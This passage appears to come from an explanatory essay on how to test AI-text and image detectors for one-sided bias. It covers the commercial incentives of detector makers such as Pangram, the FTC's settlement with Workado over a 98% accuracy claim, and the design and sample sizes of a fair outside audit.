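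A more direct test is to change only the feature that supposedly triggers the bias. An investigator could take an old newspaper column about one party's tax plan, replace the party's name with its rival's, and compare the scores. A consistent change across hundreds of columns would show that the detector's score depends on the name. This wouldn't establish intent, because a classifier can learn that dependence by accident if one party's name appears more often in the AI-written examples it was trained on. The test is harder with pictures, because generative edits leave traces that can affect the score.

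In theory, a maker could also hide behaviour in a detector that no feasible outside test would reveal.

### What makers stand to gain

Commercial detector companies keep most of their training data secret, and fear of AI writing increases demand for their products. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) argues that Pangram helps create this fear. Four Pangram employees co-wrote the University of Maryland study that found AI text in American newspapers, and the researchers published a searchable database of the articles. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, urged publishers to moderate AI content strictly. He also used the detector to accuse journalists by name on social media.

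In one post, Spero wrote that Pangram had scanned 871 articles by a journalist at a British newspaper and classified nine from two weeks in February 2026 as fully AI-generated. Requarth contrasts this with the technical report that Spero co-wrote in 2024, which strongly discouraged anyone from using the classifier as the sole judge of plagiarism. OriginalityAI's stricter terms of service forbid customers to use its output about a person for any purpose that could affect that person legally or materially, including decisions about education and employment.

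Requarth also cites James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal, who used Pangram's website to recheck three opinion pieces that the Maryland study had identified as AI-generated. The site rated one 100% human, one 44% AI and one 100% AI. The first writer said he used ChatGPT only to check grammar, the second said he didn't use AI, and the third said she had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text. An update to the detector could explain the different results, but writers named in a public database still have to defend themselves against the earlier results.

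In April 2026 Requarth corrected his article after talking to independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even in short passages, and no longer thinks detectors are useful only for measuring trends. He still thinks companies underestimate their detectors' errors in practice, and still objects to Spero's public accusations. He leaves open whether Spero is on a sincere crusade or running a publicity campaign.

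He argues that Pangram has a conflict of interest, not that it slants its detector against particular people. A company that profits from alarm has a reason to report a lot of AI text overall, but not necessarily to target one political side. However, the choice of whom to scan can produce one-sided accusations even if the detector is perfect. Suppose 5% of the columnists at each of two newspapers secretly use AI, and a company scans only one paper's 200 columnists. It would correctly identify ten AI users, all from that paper.

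Detector makers can argue that secrecy keeps cheats from learning how to evade detection. That is a good reason to withhold a detector's internal weights or the prompts behind its training examples, but not its error rates. A student who learns that a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of essays by non-native writers can't use that figure to disguise an AI essay. Determined evaders can also learn a lot by trial and error, now that any Substack user can scan a post.

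Makers can also answer that false flags hurt their business, and this argument has some merit. GPTZero turns low-confidence AI verdicts into human ones, so it misses some AI content it would otherwise have caught. Pangram, which received nine million dollars from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in July 2026, would risk its contracts if someone proved it was rigging results. Spero told Columbia Journalism Review that he already struggles to overcome the reputation of earlier detectors, and that people ask him why they should believe his is good when a dozen others "sucked".

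Detector companies sell mostly to schools, publishers and platforms, but false flags harm students and writers. A company loses business over these mistakes only if its customers find out about them and care. Mistakes that affect a small group barely change the average error rate, so companies have less commercial incentive to fix them than to fix more widespread mistakes.

The fact-checks of the burnt child's photograph and the café video contain no evidence that the makers of AI or Not or Hive intended the wrong answers, and Requarth's criticism of Pangram contains no evidence of such intent either. Secret data and a financial interest are reasons to examine a detector closely, but almost every company that sells one has both, so they can't be used to tell a dishonest maker from an honest one.

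### Workado's claim of 98% accuracy

Regulators can act against a detector company for misleading advertising without showing that it meant to harm a particular group. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had claimed that its text detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's users submitted marketing copy.

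According to the FTC's announcement, the company had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In testing, the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic text. The FTC describes this figure in two ways. The detector missed almost half of the AI-generated text if the figure refers only to that, or did little better than chance if it refers to an even mix of human and AI text.

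A model that works on academic writing but fails on marketing copy is biased, and Workado was in a position to know about it. But the FTC's complaint alleged that the accuracy claim Workado made to its customers was false, misleading or unsupported at the time. Workado could have made such a claim without intending to disadvantage marketing writers. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations.

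The FTC says its commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado may no longer advertise how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order covered detectors for images and video as well as text, and required Workado to describe its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Such a disclosure rule would also help outsiders check for bias, provided that the evidence broke down the errors by group.

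### An audit that both sides could accept

An outside audit can test whether a detector makes more mistakes on one side's genuine material. Suppose the dispute concerns photographs from a war. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect original camera files from photographers on both sides, and confirm where each picture came from without using a detector.
2. Pair each picture with one from the other side that shows a similar scene, such as a funeral or a damaged street, in similar light and from a similar camera.
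3. Publish a plan that fixes the pairs, the thresholds, the treatment of unclear verdicts and the statistical test.
4. Save all the pictures at the same size and JPEG quality, then run them in random order through one frozen version of the detector, starting a new session for each.
5. Publish every score, whatever the result.

People from both sides should approve the pairs before anyone sees a score, so that neither side can later object that the auditor picked unusually easy pictures for the other. The auditor should also record the detector's version, because an update during the test could make the two groups' results impossible to compare. After The Intercept got contradictory answers about the White House picture, for instance, nobody outside Google could repeat the original check under the same conditions.

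The auditor should also run the pictures as people originally posted them, because this tests what each side actually experiences. Equalising the formats tests how the detector treats comparable photographs. If a gap appears only in the posted pictures, compression or editing is the likely cause. If it remains when the formats are equal, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the subjects or the cameras.

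An auditor usually needs the maker's cooperation to get a frozen version of the detector, so the maker could supply a copy that performs better than the one customers use. The auditor can check for this by submitting a random sample of the test pictures through ordinary customer accounts on the same day and comparing the scores.

The number of photographs depends on the gap that the audit needs to detect. With p₁ and p₂ for the two false positive rates, the usual approximation is

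n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a detector with equal rates has a 5% chance of appearing unequal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit has an 80% chance of finding a gap of the stated size. The audit needs about 765 genuine photographs from each side to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%.

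| False positive rates to tell apart | Genuine items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 1% and 3% | about 765 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.01% and 0.03% | about 78,500 |

A threefold gap in error rates between two sides is therefore much harder to find in an accurate detector than in a poor one. NewsGuard's test of 15 authentic photographs was large enough to show that a tool that flagged 40% of them was unreliable, but far too small to compare error rates between two sides. For a detector with an error rate near 1 in 10,000, the audit would need more genuine items per side than all seven public tests of Pangram combined. A gap between 0.01% and 0.03% would harm very few people, though, unless the detector scanned enormous numbers of items.

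These figures assume that errors are independent. If each photographer supplies m pictures and the correlation between flags on one photographer's pictures is ρ, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five pictures per photographer and a correlation of 0.25, the multiplier is 2, so the audit needs about 1,530 photographs per side. Using one picture per photographer removes the multiplier but requires 765 photographers per side.

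Suppose the detector wrongly flags 8 of 765 photographs from one side and 23 of 765 from the other. If the true error rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The true gap is likely between about 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points, so the audit would be good evidence that the error rates differ, but only a rough measure of how much. If the detector wrongly flagged 8 from each side, the true rates could still differ by up to 1 percentage point in either direction.

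The published plan also limits false alarms. An auditor who tests five unbiased detectors has a 23% chance of finding a "significant" gap at the 5% level. Someone who tests many detectors, thresholds and groups can nearly always find a gap to publish, and a company can just as easily pick the comparisons that favour it.

A detector could wrongly flag both sides' genuine photographs at the same rate and still miss more of one side's fakes. Testing for this requires a second set of matched pictures that are known to be AI-generated and were made with the same generators and prompts. A text audit could use the same design, with unpublished essays or columns written before ChatGPT. Published ones may already be in the detector's training data, and if one side's writers appear there more often, the detector will tend to make fewer mistakes on their work.

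Even a large audit can't show whether a bias was deliberate, because it measures only errors. The maker's later behaviour can add some evidence. A company that learns of a gap and leaves it unchanged through several updates can no longer claim that it didn't notice, although the gap may have been hard to fix. A quick repair, like Google's after the Full Fact report, is consistent with an honest mistake, but a company caught in deliberate bias might also act quickly. To learn what the developers intended, an investigator would need their messages, test results and recorded reasons for choosing the data and thresholds.

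### Ways to open detectors to scrutiny

Publishing error rates by group is the easiest remedy and reveals little that would help people evade detection. A school could then see whether a detector had been tested on writers like its students. But the maker chooses the groups and the test material, and a published figure, like Workado's 98%, may not apply to the customers' texts. Nobody can check the rates unless they come with sample sizes, thresholds and the detector's version.

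Independent auditors could go further by examining the training data and the records of known failures under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep both from evaders. Of these remedies, only an audit can produce direct evidence about intent. It depends on trust in the auditor, who should not be an employee or need the company's approval to publish. The Maryland study was useful research, but Pangram's employees could not have judged Pangram independently.

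Open data lets anyone look for skews and retrain a detector without them. Its value depends on whether it matches the product people use. Pangram's open version wrongly flags far more old webpages than its commercial version, so an investigator who found a bias in the open version would still have to test the commercial one for it. Openness also helps evaders more than the other remedies do, because evaders can practise against the released detector as often as they like.

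The legal duties in force in 2026 cover only part of the problem. The US ban on deceptive practices applies to other detector companies too, so they need evidence for the accuracy they advertise. But that rule gives a company little reason to measure its accuracy for different groups if it makes no claim about them, and the FTC's order binds only Workado. The EU's marking rules, in force since August, apply to companies that provide AI generators. They don't require a company that only sells a detector to publish its false positive rate for each group.

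Large customers can ask for more than the law requires. A university or a platform such as Substack could refuse to sign a contract unless the detector's maker disclosed error rates for each group, gave advance notice of updates and allowed an outside audit. The maker would then have to give up some secrecy or risk losing the sale, and people who can't choose which detector is used on them would get some protection.
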